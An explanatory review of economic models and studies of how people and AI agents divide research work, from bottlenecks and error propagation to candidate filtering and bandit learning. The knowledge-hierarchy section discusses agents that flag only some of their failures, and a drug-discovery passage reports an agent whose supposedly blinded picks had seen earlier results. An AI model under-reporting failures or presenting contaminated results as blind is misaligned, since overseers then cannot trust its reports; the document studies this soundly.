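Taking over a step in the middle of an agent's work is worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs the time spent on the interruption as well as on the step itself. Suppose an agent searches the literature, a chemist or the agent chooses the reaction conditions, and the agent then runs a simulation. The chemist could choose the conditions in 10 minutes, which is less than the 15 minutes she would later spend repairing the agent's worse choice. But she would also need 10 minutes to read what the agent found and 10 minutes to brief it again, for a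 total of 30 minutes. She therefore saves 15 minutes by leaving the step to the agent.

Demirer and colleagues also find that the gains from AI depend on whether the steps it can do are adjacent, not just on how many there are. In their data, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. That fits the model, but neighbouring steps also tend to resemble each other, which could produce the same pattern.

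### Bottlenecks

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 20 of them have to remain human. If agents do the other 80 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share p stays human and the rest runs s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/s).

By Amdahl's law, the work that people still do limits how much AI agents can speed up a project. If people do 20 days of the work in a 100-day project, even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times faster. Cutting the human work to 10 days, with agents that do the other 80 days of work only ten times faster, makes the project 5.6 times faster. Past a certain point, a laboratory therefore gains more by saving its people's time than by buying faster agents.

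The formula also shows why oversight seems more burdensome as agents improve. Five extra days of human review lengthen the original project by 5% but the 28-day version by 18%. Whether the extra days are worthwhile depends on what the review finds, which a later section discusses.

The limit of five applies to the time a single project takes from start to finish. It assumes that the human and AI steps follow one another and that the person waits while the agents work. If she runs several projects at once and loses little time switching between them, she can finish five times as many per year, even with agents no faster than she was, because each project takes 20 days of her time instead of 100. Each project would still take 100 days to complete.

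Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. With this kind of bottleneck, the number of projects per person matters more than the speed of each project.

### When one bad step ruins the project

Amdahl's law describes how long a project takes, but not the quality of the work. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model, in which the qualities of the steps multiply. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a project has five steps and each succeeds with probability 0.9, the project succeeds with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Raising one step's probability to 0.99 raises the project's to 0.65.

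Because the steps' chances of success multiply, care in one step is more valuable when the other steps are more reliable. With the other four at 0.9, raising a step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 5.9 percentage points to the project's chance of success. If machines first raise the other four to 0.99, the same improvement adds 8.6 points. The review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor on this effect, in which more reliable automated steps make the remaining human ones more valuable. Unreliable automation makes human care less valuable: if a cheap machine takes over one of the other steps and succeeds only half the time, while the remaining three stay at 0.9, the improvement adds 3.3 points.

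Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a person has a fixed amount of time and can spend the time a machine frees on the remaining steps. In a simple version of their idea, a researcher has 10 hours for five steps, all of which must succeed, and a step on which she spends t hours fails with probability 0.2/t. If she spends two hours on each, every step has a 90% chance of success and the project has a 59% chance. Suppose a machine takes over one step and succeeds 88% of the time. If she still spent two hours on each of the other four steps, the project's chance of success would fall to 58%. But she can now spend two and a half hours on each, which raises their chance of success to 92% and the project's to 63%.

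If the machine takes over a second step, the chance of success rises to 64%. If it takes over a third, the chance falls back to 63%, and a project run entirely by the machine would succeed only 53% of the time. The best team thus has synergy, even though the machine is worse at every step than the researcher was at her original pace.

In this example, each further step requires a more reliable machine. The first is worth automating if the machine succeeds more than 82% of the time, the second at 86%, the third at 90%, the fourth at 94% and the last at 98%. The last threshold is so high because by then she is spending all ten hours on that one step and does it very well. Gans and Goldfarb find that in other cases it is best to automate several tasks together or none at all. Estimates that add up the risk of automation task by task don't account for either effect.

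The O-ring model assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody catches and redoes a failed step. It suits a long proof or a delicate protocol, where one error can invalidate everything after it, but not brainstorming, where the only harm from useless ideas is the time it takes to read them.

### Passing on the hard problems

Instead of assigning steps in advance, a team can let the agent attempt everything and pass on what it cannot do. Luis Garicano introduced the economic model of such "knowledge hierarchies" in 2000, with human workers who ask human experts for help. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to it. In their model, problems vary in difficulty, and a worker with knowledge z can solve the easiest share z of them. Each request for help uses a share h of the expert's time, whether or not she knows the answer. An expert can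 then support n workers, each with one problem, where

h · n · (1 − z) = 1.

Suppose an expert spends half an hour on each request, so she can handle 80 in a 40-hour week. If AI agents solve 80% of problems and pass the rest to her, she can support 400 problems a week. If they solve 95%, she can support 1,600.

The quadrupling is less impressive than it looks, because the problems that reach her are also harder. If she can solve 98% of all problems, she solves 72 of the 80 she receives when the agents solve 80%, but only 48 of 80 when they solve 95%. Her contribution drops by a third, although the team solves far more. An expert who could solve everything would solve all 80 in both cases, so an improving AI favours the most knowledgeable people.

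When the AI knows more than the person, the hierarchy reverses, and the person does the routine work and asks the AI for help. Ide and Talamàs find that letting AI work autonomously produces more total output than restricting it to giving advice, because an AI that only advises cannot take over any routine work. However, their model leaves out wrong answers that everyone takes for right ones, since a worker who fails produces nothing and asks for help.

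Suppose instead that the agent flags only a share c of its failures. Far fewer problems reach the expert, and she appears to be able to support many more:

| Agent solves | Failures it flags | Problems per week | Wrong answers nobody flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | all | 400 | 0 |
| 80% | half | 800 | 80 |
| 95% | all | 1,600 | 0 |
| 95% | half | 3,200 | 80 |
| 95% | one in five | 8,000 | 320 |

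When the expert's week is full, the number of unflagged errors is 80(1 − c)/c, regardless of how many problems the agent can solve. With a more capable agent, these errors make up a smaller share of the answers, but there are just as many each week. A laboratory that judged agents by how seldom they ask for help would also pick the wrong one, because an agent that flags one failure in five looks five times as productive as an equally capable agent that flags them all.

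Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen in alignment research. If people and agents together fail to find a solution, they at least know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about research that looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people spot. They expect such errors because much of the work is hard to supervise. Their claim is not based on measurement, but it implies that a laboratory would have to measure c before relying on a hierarchy.

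A single scale of difficulty also leaves out problems that require two kinds of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) extends the model so that a problem has two difficulties, x₁ and x₂, and solving it takes enough knowledge of both kinds. Suppose the difficulties are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the AI's knowledge is (0.9, 0.5) and the person's is (0.5, 0.9). Each alone solves 45% of problems. Together they solve 65% if each passes unsolved problems to the other, and 81% if they can combine what they know within a single problem. The extra 16 points come from problems that neither could solve alone, a gain that no hierarchy with a single scale of knowledge can produce.

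### Deciding and executing

A popular proposal is that people should decide and AI should execute. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2025) model this proposal in *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* by splitting every skill into a decision-level part, such as working out how to solve a programming problem, and an action-level part, such as writing the code. Each part has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and a worker's performance on it is an average ability plus random noise. The errors on all the parts combine into one job error, for example by averaging. The job succeeds if that error is at most a threshold τ.

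When a job has many parts and the noise in each is independent, the noise largely cancels out and the job error stays close to its expected value. A small drop in the expected error, from just above the threshold τ to just below it, then takes success from nearly impossible to nearly certain. In one simulated job with 20 skills, raising the worker's decision ability from 0.492 to 0.513 raised the chance of success from 20% to 80%.

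Their main theorem on combining workers builds on this jump. Let worker 1 be better at deciding and worker 2 better at executing. Let P₂ be the chance of success when worker 2 does both, and P₁₂ the chance when worker 1 decides and worker 2 executes. Choose a small number θ. Suppose the pair's expected error would be at most τ even if worker 1's decision ability were lower by a margin γ₁, and worker 2's own expected error would be at least τ even if their decision ability were higher by a margin γ₂. Then

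P₁₂ − P₂ ≥ 1 − 2θ.

With θ = 0.05, combining the two workers raises the chance of success by at least 90 percentage points. The margins grow with the noise and, when errors are averaged, shrink as the number of skills increases. The theorem compares the pair only with worker 2. Synergy also requires the pair to beat worker 1, which follows from a similar condition on execution.

In an example from Celis and colleagues, one worker has abilities of 0.5 in deciding and 0.4 in executing, and the other has the reverse. Each succeeds 40% of the time alone, but together they almost always succeed, even though the pair's average error is only two to three percentage points lower than either worker's. The success rate rises so much because each worker alone was only narrowly failing at the job. On a much easier or much harder job, the same pair would gain almost nothing.

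Time is not scarce in this model, so the division of work depends on absolute advantage. If the AI is better at both deciding and executing, the person adds nothing. The model also lets the pair combine their abilities without loss, as if an agent could carry out a person's decisions without misunderstanding them and the person could decide well without having done the work. When errors are averaged, excellent execution can make up for a poor decision. That seems wrong for discovery, where careful laboratory work cannot make up for a badly chosen question. Celis and colleagues also consider using the worst error instead of the average, which can make the jump much less sharp.

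The jump is also weaker when errors are dependent. In a simulation of a computer programmer's job, raising the chance of success from 20% to 80% took an increase in decision ability of 0.27 when errors were independent and 0.44 when a worker's good or bad day affected 40% of the parts. The simulation used official job descriptions, benchmark scores for people and for PaLM (a Google language model from 2022), and GPT-4o's estimates of how much of each skill consists of making decisions. It didn't test real pairs, so it doesn't show how well actual teams perform.

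### Strengths in building theories

All of these models take the abilities of people and AI as given. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) measured some of these abilities in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*. They asked 73 scholars, 60 of them doctoral students, and 25 language models to predict which features of an academic paper go with a discussion of racial or gender inequality, propose a theory that explained their predictions, and revise that theory after seeing the results. A score of 1 meant full agreement with the patterns that a machine-learning analysis had found in the data, and 0 meant no better than chance.

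On the effects of single features, the average model scored about the same as the average scholar for race (0.42 against 0.41) and slightly higher for gender (0.62 against 0.58). On how pairs of features interact, the models scored much higher than the scholars for race (0.40 against 0.13), and both groups were near chance for gender.

The scholars overtook the models when predictions were pooled, scoring 0.58 to the models' 0.48 on single features for race. Pooling raised the scholars' score by 0.17 but the models' by only 0.06, as the models' predictions were much more alike. The scholars still led when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size, so their larger number does not explain the lead. This suggests using models for individual predictions and several people for variety.

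The study also raises doubts about how well people judge finished theories. Raters who did not know who wrote each theory preferred the models' theories, which were longer and had more causal paths. More complex theories got higher ratings but did not make better predictions. Having a human reviewer pick the most impressive of an agent's theories may therefore do little to improve accuracy.

After the results came in, the models revised their theories more than the scholars did. The scholars revised theirs more when their predictions had been worse, while the models' revisions had no clear relation to their errors. This may be a reason to keep people involved in interpreting failed predictions. But Li and colleagues scored people and models separately, so they did not test a joint team. Their benchmark also consists of correlations in one corpus, and a theory can be valuable without predicting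 them.

### What author teams report doing

In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how scientists divide their work, using statements of who did what in 137,120 papers with several authors. These statements use 14 standard roles, such as conceptualization, software and validation. Between 2022 and 2025, the average number of roles per author fell from 4.78 to 4.56. Co-authors' roles also overlapped less, mainly because fewer people shared the same role.

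The roles reported in papers shifted slightly between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. The share of papers that reported software work rose from 40.6% to 43.4%, and the share that reported validation rose from 54.1% to 55.2%. Papers that reported conceptualization or supervision became less common. The rise in validation is what one would expect if people increasingly check what AI produces. But software work rose and conceptualization fell, whereas one might expect software work to fall and conceptualization to hold steady if people were keeping the decisions and handing the execution to AI.

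Contribution statements may be a poor guide to how people and AI divide the work, because they list only human contributors. Someone who has an agent write all the code can still claim the software role. Zheng and colleagues could not observe who used AI, so they estimated it from writing style. Papers with more AI-like writing were more likely to report software and validation work, even after adjusting for field, year and team size. Remote work and changes in funding could also have altered how teams divide their labour. The study documents changing habits, but it does not test how well human–AI teams perform, because it did not compare the quality of discoveries with and without AI.

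### Automated researchers against 28 people

The August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, comes closer to a test. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models to avoid ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model, saw the scores and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed, averaged over several benchmarks. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

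For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human ideas closed 20%.

That contrast is less informative than it looks because the 20% is the average of the human ideas, while the 85% comes from the best methods the agents found. Anthropic gives the agents' lead over the best human idea for deception as 20%. The researchers also had only one attempt and never saw a result, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If both groups' scores came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 agent methods would still beat the best of four human ideas by about 1.6 standard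 deviations on average. Being able to try 150 ideas is a real advantage of agents that are cheap to run, but it doesn't mean their ideas are better on average. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison.

They also combined the two in 30 further runs, where the agents started from one human idea each, had to give it a fair try, and could then change or abandon it. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. V(H,A) was about equal to V(A), so these teams had no measurable synergy.

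This is the closest any of the three studies came to testing a joint team, but the only human contribution it tested was an idea given to the agents at the start. No researcher watched the results come in or redirected the agents. In both sets of runs, people had already chosen the problems and the benchmarks. The benchmarks scored every attempt, so the runs avoided the main weakness of a knowledge hierarchy, its reliance on agents recognising their own failures. Chen and colleagues propose that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine the best ones. The experiment supports giving agents the search, at least where a benchmark exists, but it did not test whether human refinement improves the methods they find.

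### How the division changed in chess

Chess has a longer record of human–computer teams than science does. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before. Kasparov said he drew because the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Celis and colleagues derive the same effect in their model, where the gap between people narrows when they differ mainly in execution and an AI takes it over.

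In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The programs did most of the calculating, while the amateurs decided which positions to examine more deeply and which program's analysis to rely on. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than strength at chess.

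Programs have since become so much stronger than any person that overruling their moves is usually a mistake. People now mostly do preparation, such as choosing openings and deciding where to spend computing time. Amin and colleagues show something similar in a formal model. When people ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's, there is a level of AI ability beyond which the AI does better alone than with the person. If the overlap is severe, that level equals the person's own ability, and the pair never beats both of its members. A stronger AI can therefore end the benefit of human involvement even when people still have information it lacks.

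Research may not follow the same course as chess, because the rules of chess define what counts as winning. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of automated science, King (2026) notes that machines now beat the best chess players but judges that people are still better at recognising important questions and at the tacit side of laboratory work. He gives no measurements to support this judgement, and the experiment with human starting ideas did not test it, because its questions were fixed in advance.

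## If discovery is a search, what do human judgement and AI each add?

A laboratory with thousands of candidate molecules and money for a few dozen tests has to decide what to test first and when to give up. Economists treat this as a search problem. AI can supply more candidates, predict which ones will work or make the tests cheaper. A person often decides which of the AI's suggestions get tested, and that choice can raise or lower the number of discoveries.

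### Testing in order of promise

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a laboratory that ranks its candidates by their predicted chance of success and tests them one at a time from the top. The laboratory stops at the first success, or when the next test is no longer worth its cost. The predictions can come from a theory, a chemist's intuition or an AI.

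Let q_z be the chance that the candidate at place z in the ranking works, given that all those above it have failed. If a success is worth 1 and a test costs c, the laboratory should run the next test as long as

q_z ≥ c.

The chance of having no success after z tests is S(z) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_z), with S(0) = 1. If the laboratory is willing to run up to z* tests, its chance of a discovery is 1 − S(z*), and its expected profit is

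the sum of S(z − 1)·(q_z − c) for z from 1 to z*.

Suppose a working molecule is worth $4,000 and a test costs $200, so c is 5%. There are ten candidates, at most one of them works, and the chance that one does is 60%. The chemist cannot tell them apart by intuition, so each has a 6% chance. All ten are worth testing, because every failure makes the remaining ones more likely to work. An AI then gives one candidate a 42% chance and the other nine 2% each. If the favourite fails, the next candidate's chance is only 2/58, or 3.4%, which is below c, so the laboratory stops.

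| Ranking by | Cost of a test | Most tests it will run | Tests expected | Chance of a discovery | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | $200 | 10 | 7.3 | 60% | $940 |
| AI | $200 | 1 | 1 | 42% | $1,480 |
| Intuition | $80 | 10 | 7.3 | 60% | $1,816 |
| AI | $80 | 10 | 5.5 | 60% | $1,960 |

When tests cost $200, the better predictions raise the profit but make a discovery less likely, because they give the laboratory a good reason to stop early. The lower chance of a discovery doesn't count against the AI if there are other problems to work on, since the money for one search by intuition would pay for seven searches with the AI, which together would make about three discoveries. But someone who needs a drug for this disease would rather the laboratory ran the ten tests.

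Better prediction can also increase the number of tests. If intuition gave each of the ten candidates a 3% chance, none would be worth testing. If an AI revised four of those estimates to 6% and the rest to 1%, up to four tests would be worthwhile. Agrawal and colleagues show that better prediction makes discovery both more likely and faster if the maximum number of tests stays the same and the chance of success rises within the first test, the first two tests, and so on down the ranking. If the laboratory adjusts that maximum, discovery can become less likely or slower.

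### A larger pool, a better ranking and cheaper tests

Adding candidates helps a laboratory when a ranking can place the best ones at the top. If the laboratory tests at random, more candidates help only if the new ones are better on average. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares two searches by docking, in which software estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. A library of 2.6 billion molecules gave about 200 times as many high scores as one of 7 million, and its molecules that worked in the laboratory were more potent. However, only 34 molecules from the smaller library were tested in the laboratory, too few for a firm comparison.

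With libraries of this size, even the software's predictions take a lot of computing, so it helps to rank the molecules before docking them. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* reports a method that found half of the high-scoring molecules in a library of 13.2 billion after docking 0.03% of it. Finding as many in random order would have meant docking half the library. A high score is only the software's prediction and does not show that a molecule works as a drug.

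Cheaper tests change when the laboratory should stop. At $80 a test, the nine unlikely candidates in the example become worth testing, and the chance of a discovery with the AI goes back up to 60%. In the table, the cheaper test is worth $876 to the laboratory that relies on intuition but only $480 to the one with the AI, which runs fewer tests. Better prediction therefore makes better testing less valuable in this example, whereas Agrawal and colleagues describe the two as complements, each making the other more valuable. They are complements only when the AI makes more tests worth running, for instance by making more projects worth starting. That may well be the usual case, but better prediction alone does not guarantee it.

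Testing all ten candidates at once takes only as long as one test, but the laboratory can't stop after a success, so the cost is $2,000, compared with an average of $1,460 for testing them in turn. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect laboratories to favour parallel testing when tests are slow and sequential testing when they are fast. Parallel testing also leaves a person no chance to intervene midway.

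### When only the best find counts

The basic model treats all successes as equally valuable. In practice one drug may be worth a hundred times another, and a laboratory that develops only its best find gets nothing from the runner-up. The order of testing should then follow a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. For a candidate that has a chance q of being worth v, and is otherwise worthless, it is to test in order of

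v − c/q.

Two candidates have the same average value of $1,000 if one has a 50% chance of being worth $2,000 and the other has a 10% chance of being worth $10,000. If each test costs $200, the rule gives $1,600 for the safe candidate and $8,000 for the long shot. Testing the long shot first has an expected profit of $1,520, compared with $1,500 for testing the safe one first, because if the long shot works there is no need to test the safe one. The difference is small here, but a reviewer who sorts candidates by their chance of success will put every such pair in the wrong order.

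Variety also has a value of its own when only the best find counts. Suppose the values of the candidates are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any two on the list have a correlation of r. The best of n candidates is then worth, on average,

μ + σ·√(1 − r)·m_n,

where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for n = 20 and 2.51 for n = 100.

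Suppose an AI's 20 picks have a mean value of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, but are similar enough that their values are correlated (r = 0.75). The best of them has an expected value of about 59. The best of 20 uncorrelated picks with the same standard deviation has an expected value of about 66, even if their mean is only 47. Increasing the number of similar picks to 100 would raise their expected best to only about 63. A person whose suggestions are worse on average can therefore improve the best find by suggesting different things. The scholars in the theory-building study by Li and colleagues might have been useful in this way, since their predictions were much less alike than the models'. If the total value of all the finds matters instead, variety doesn't increase the expected total, so the list with the higher mean is better.

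### The person as a filter

Often the person only decides which of the AI's suggestions to test. Suppose an AI proposes 100 candidates, 8 of which are good, and the laboratory can run 50 tests. Testing 50 at random finds 4 good ones on average. A chemist who passes 80% of the good candidates and 40% of the bad ones selects 6.4 good and 36.8 bad candidates. The laboratory uses the remaining 6.8 tests on candidates she rejected and finds another 0.2 good ones, for a total of about 6.6.

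A second chemist also passes 40% of the bad candidates, but he passes only 20% of the good ones, because most good candidates are unfamiliar and he distrusts unfamiliar ideas. His list contains 1.6 good candidates, and 11.6 spare tests on his rejects find another 1.2, for a total of about 2.8. Testing at random would have found more. He still classifies 57% of the candidates correctly, compared with 62% for the first chemist. These figures are close because nearly all the candidates are bad, and both chemists pass the same share of the bad ones.

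To see the general rule, let G be the number of good candidates, B the number of bad ones and N = G + B. A filter passes a share a of the good and a share b of the bad. Random tests succeed at the rate G/N, and tests of the passed candidates succeed at the rate aG/(aG + bB). The second rate is higher exactly when a(G + B) > aG + bB, which simplifies to

a > b.

So under a fixed test budget, a filter helps only if it passes good candidates at a higher rate than bad ones. With T tests and P = aG + bB candidates passed, and any spare tests spent on the rejects, the gain over random testing is

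(a − b) · (GB/N) · min(T/P, (N − T)/(N − P)).

The last factor is largest when the filter passes as many candidates as the laboratory can test. It falls to zero as T approaches N, because a laboratory that can test every candidate does not need a filter. With 90 tests instead of 50, the two chemists would find 7.7 and 7.0 good candidates, compared with 7.2 from random selection. Running more tests therefore reduces both the benefit of a good reviewer and the harm from a bad one.

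Random testing is a weak baseline, though, because the AI usually also ranks its candidates. Suppose the AI's top 50 contain 6 of the 8 good candidates, the chemists' pass rates are the same throughout the ranking, and spare tests go to the highest-ranked candidates the chemists rejected.

| How the AI orders the 100 candidates | No filter | Passes 80% of good, 40% of bad | Passes 20% of good, 40% of bad |
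|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| 6 of the 8 good ones in its top 50 | 6 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| 7 of the 8 good ones in its top 50 | 7 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

The better chemist adds 2.6 discoveries to a random list but only 0.7 to the AI's ranking. If the AI improves slightly, to 7 of 8, following her advice makes the result a little worse, because a candidate she likes from the bottom half is then less likely to be good than one she rejects from the top half. The chemist who distrusts unfamiliar ideas reduces the number of discoveries by 1.2 when the list is random and by 3.3 when the AI is at its best. As with overrides, when the AI is better, a good filter helps less and a bad one does more harm, at least where the person has a veto and the number of tests is fixed.

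### How experts' choices turned out

The closest evidence to a direct test comes from 1,521 molecules that an earlier project chose after docking and then tested in the laboratory. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), which describes an AI agent for drug discovery, re-analyses them by how they were selected. Manual picks worked in 45 of 174 cases (25.9%), automatic picks in 149 of 776 (19.2%), and picks labelled "auto/manual" in 104 of 560 (18.6%). The last label presumably means that people chose from a machine's selection.

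The manual picks that worked also bound more tightly, with a median inhibition constant of 61 micromolar against 173 for the automatic ones (lower means tighter). This mildly favours human judgement, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in hit rates runs from about 0 to 14 percentage points, and nobody assigned molecules to the groups at random. The mixed group did no better than the automatic one, as we would expect if a and b were about equal.

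The agent also picked 50 of the tested molecules itself, and 26 of them (52%) had worked. This is not a fair comparison with the human selections, which all had far lower success rates, because the agent had already analysed the test results in the same conversation. The results were also still in its database, although the prompt called the choice blinded.

Studies of experts choosing among an AI's hypotheses have been much smaller. Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026), in *Hakken*, had a system predict undocumented relationships between biological entities related to ageing, and 1.54 million predictions cleared its confidence threshold. An automatic pipeline narrowed the list, and experts then chose three predictions that they found interesting and relevant. An outside laboratory confirmed two of them. With only three predictions tested, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from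 9% to 99%. One of the confirmed predictions was also easy to satisfy, because it claimed only that the gene TP53 affects the expression of another gene, and either a rise or a fall would have counted.

In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared three drug targets for liver scarring suggested by Google's Co-Scientist with two others that one of the researchers chose from the literature. In miniature livers grown from human cells, drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring, while drugs against the researcher's two targets did not. If chance alone had determined which two of the five targets succeeded, both would have been the AI's 30% of the time. Because the researcher chose his own targets instead of filtering the AI's, the experiment compares two sources of ideas and does not test human judgement as a filter.

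Another system, the AI scientist Kosmos, did less well. *When AI Does Science* (2025) checked three of its hypotheses in radiation biology, and two failed. The paper recommends treating an AI's output as hypotheses to falsify, which is sensible whatever the true success rate.

Expert ratings are easier to collect than laboratory results, but they are a weak substitute. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, asked biomedical experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5. With only 11 goals, the difference could easily be luck. Gottweis and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective and not as ground truth.

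A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI and materials discovery is still cited, but it should not count as evidence either way. In May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

None of these studies of AI-generated hypotheses shows whether a exceeds b, because none tested a random sample of the hypotheses the experts rejected. A high hit rate among the chosen hypotheses may mean only that the AI's list was good. A laboratory can check whether its filter works without knowing a and b separately, by testing some passed and some rejected candidates to see whether the passed ones succeed more often. In the example with 100 candidates, those the better chemist passes succeed 15% of the time and those she rejects succeed 3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the laboratory would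 need to test nearly 90 candidates of each kind. That is expensive, but a laboratory that reviews thousands of AI suggestions a year could afford it, and without such tests it won't know whether its chemist's filtering helps.

### Deciding where to look

A filter and a ranking can only work on candidates that somebody has thought of. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) presents a later model that divides research into four stages (question, idea, design and test) and multiplies their productivities. When a team looks for ideas in this model, people can use their judgement to choose which part of an enormous space to search and to decide whether a find is good enough to take further. Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that people will keep these roles, and they do not rule out that AI will eventually match human judgement.

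Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, tested how well AI agents choose where to measure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each had to find an equation linking an outcome to three inputs. The outcome fell smoothly as one input rose, except for a narrow peak covering 7% of that input's range. The starting data missed the peak. In each of 12 rounds, the agent could propose up to three equations and then choose two new points to measure.

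Choosing all 24 points at random would have put at least one in the peak region 82% of the time (1 − 0.93²⁴ = 0.82). Sonnet 5.5 put a point there in 19 of 32 trials (59%) and GPT-6.1-Sol in only one (3%). Sonnet 5.5 found the correct equation in seven trials, and GPT-6.1-Sol never found it.

The agents did badly by following standard scientific advice. They saw their earlier equations ranked by a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Until a measurement landed on the peak, the extra parameters needed to describe it didn't improve the fit, so smooth curves ranked highest. It is also standard to measure where the leading theories disagree. The smooth curves disagreed mostly at one end of the range, where they were steepest, and hardly at all in the unmeasured gap containing the peak. GPT-6.1-Sol followed this second principle more closely than Sonnet 5.5 did. It took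 70% of its measurements at just two input values, trying to distinguish curves that typically differed by less than the noise in a single measurement.

In the search model, the peak had a predicted chance of success near zero, so it never ranked high enough to be tested. More accurate predictions about the smooth curves would not have helped. A laboratory can guard against missing such peaks by sometimes testing candidates that its model ranks low. The next section discusses this trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

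Sonnet 5.5 was much better at interpreting a surprise than at finding one. Cang ran it on 32 more trials, and it measured something in the peak region in half of all 64. It found the right equation in all ten trials in which it measured three or more positions there, but in only one of the 22 in which it measured one or two. Timing explains part of this difference, because an agent that hits the peak in the last rounds has no measurements left to follow it up.

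No people took part, so the experiment does not show that a scientist would have looked in the right place. Cang also points out that people tend to test what they already believe. Filling the gaps doesn't take much judgement either. A simple rule that always measured the middle of the widest unmeasured interval reached the peak region in 30 of 32 trials by the sixth round and in all 32 by the end. But the rule, unlike the agents, was given the input to search along.

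## How does a team learn what works and how far to trust its AI?

A laboratory learns mostly from its own results which kinds of candidates work and how reliable its AI is. It sees results only for the options it tries, so a chemist who uses her own synthesis never finds out whether the AI's would have worked. Choosing repeatedly under this restriction is called a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. The team has to balance exploration (trying an option to learn about it) against exploitation (using the option that looks best now).

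Suppose option k succeeds with probability μ_k, and μ* is the highest of these probabilities. The usual measure of performance is regret, the number of successes lost by not using the best option from the start. After T trials it is

R(T) = T·μ* − (expected number of successes).

If two research directions succeed 60% and 40% of the time, each test of the worse one yields on average 0.2 fewer successes than a test of the better one, so 20 such tests give a regret of 4 successes.

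Always choosing what looks best can make regret grow without limit, because a good direction that fails its first two tests through bad luck may never get a third. Confidence-bound rules avoid this by scoring each option on how good it could still plausibly be. In a well-known version, published by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer in 2002, the laboratory tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest

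m_k + √(2·ln t / n_k),

where m_k is the option's share of successes so far, n_k the number of times the laboratory has tried it, and t the number of trials of all options together.

Suppose direction A has worked in 12 of 20 tests and direction B in 2 of 4. A scores 0.60 + 0.56 = 1.16 and B scores 0.50 + 1.26 = 1.76, so the laboratory tests B next. (The scores are not probabilities and can exceed 1.) If B then fails four times, its score drops to 1.16 while A's is 1.18, and the laboratory returns to A. B's score rises slowly as t grows, so the laboratory still tests B, but less and less often. For fixed success rates, regret under this rule grows only with the logarithm of T.

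That guarantee is less useful when successes are rare. The rule needs tens of thousands of tests to tell a direction that works 4% of the time from one that works 2% of the time. Tighter bounds reduce that to around a thousand, which is still more than most laboratories can run, so they have to start from what somebody already believes about the directions.

### Expert beliefs about research directions

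One can treat an expert's belief as a set of imaginary past results. Suppose a chemist is as confident in a direction as if she had seen it work in 8 of 10 tests, and the alternative is known to work half the time. If the direction's true success rate is 80%, her belief makes her less likely to abandon it after an unlucky failure. One failure lowers her estimate only to 73%, still above the alternative's 50%. A newcomer who starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure would drop to 33% after the same result and might abandon the direction.

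Now suppose she is wrong and the direction works only 20% of the time. Let m be the number of imaginary results (10), p₀ the success rate she believes in (0.8), c the alternative's rate (0.5) and p the true rate. If the results arrive at their average rate, her estimate falls below c after

n = m(p₀ − c)/(c − p)

tests, which is 10 here. Each costs c − p, so the whole mistake costs m(p₀ − c), or 3 successes. The true rate has dropped out of the cost. A direction that works 40% of the time would also cost her 3 successes, because she would need 30 tests to notice.

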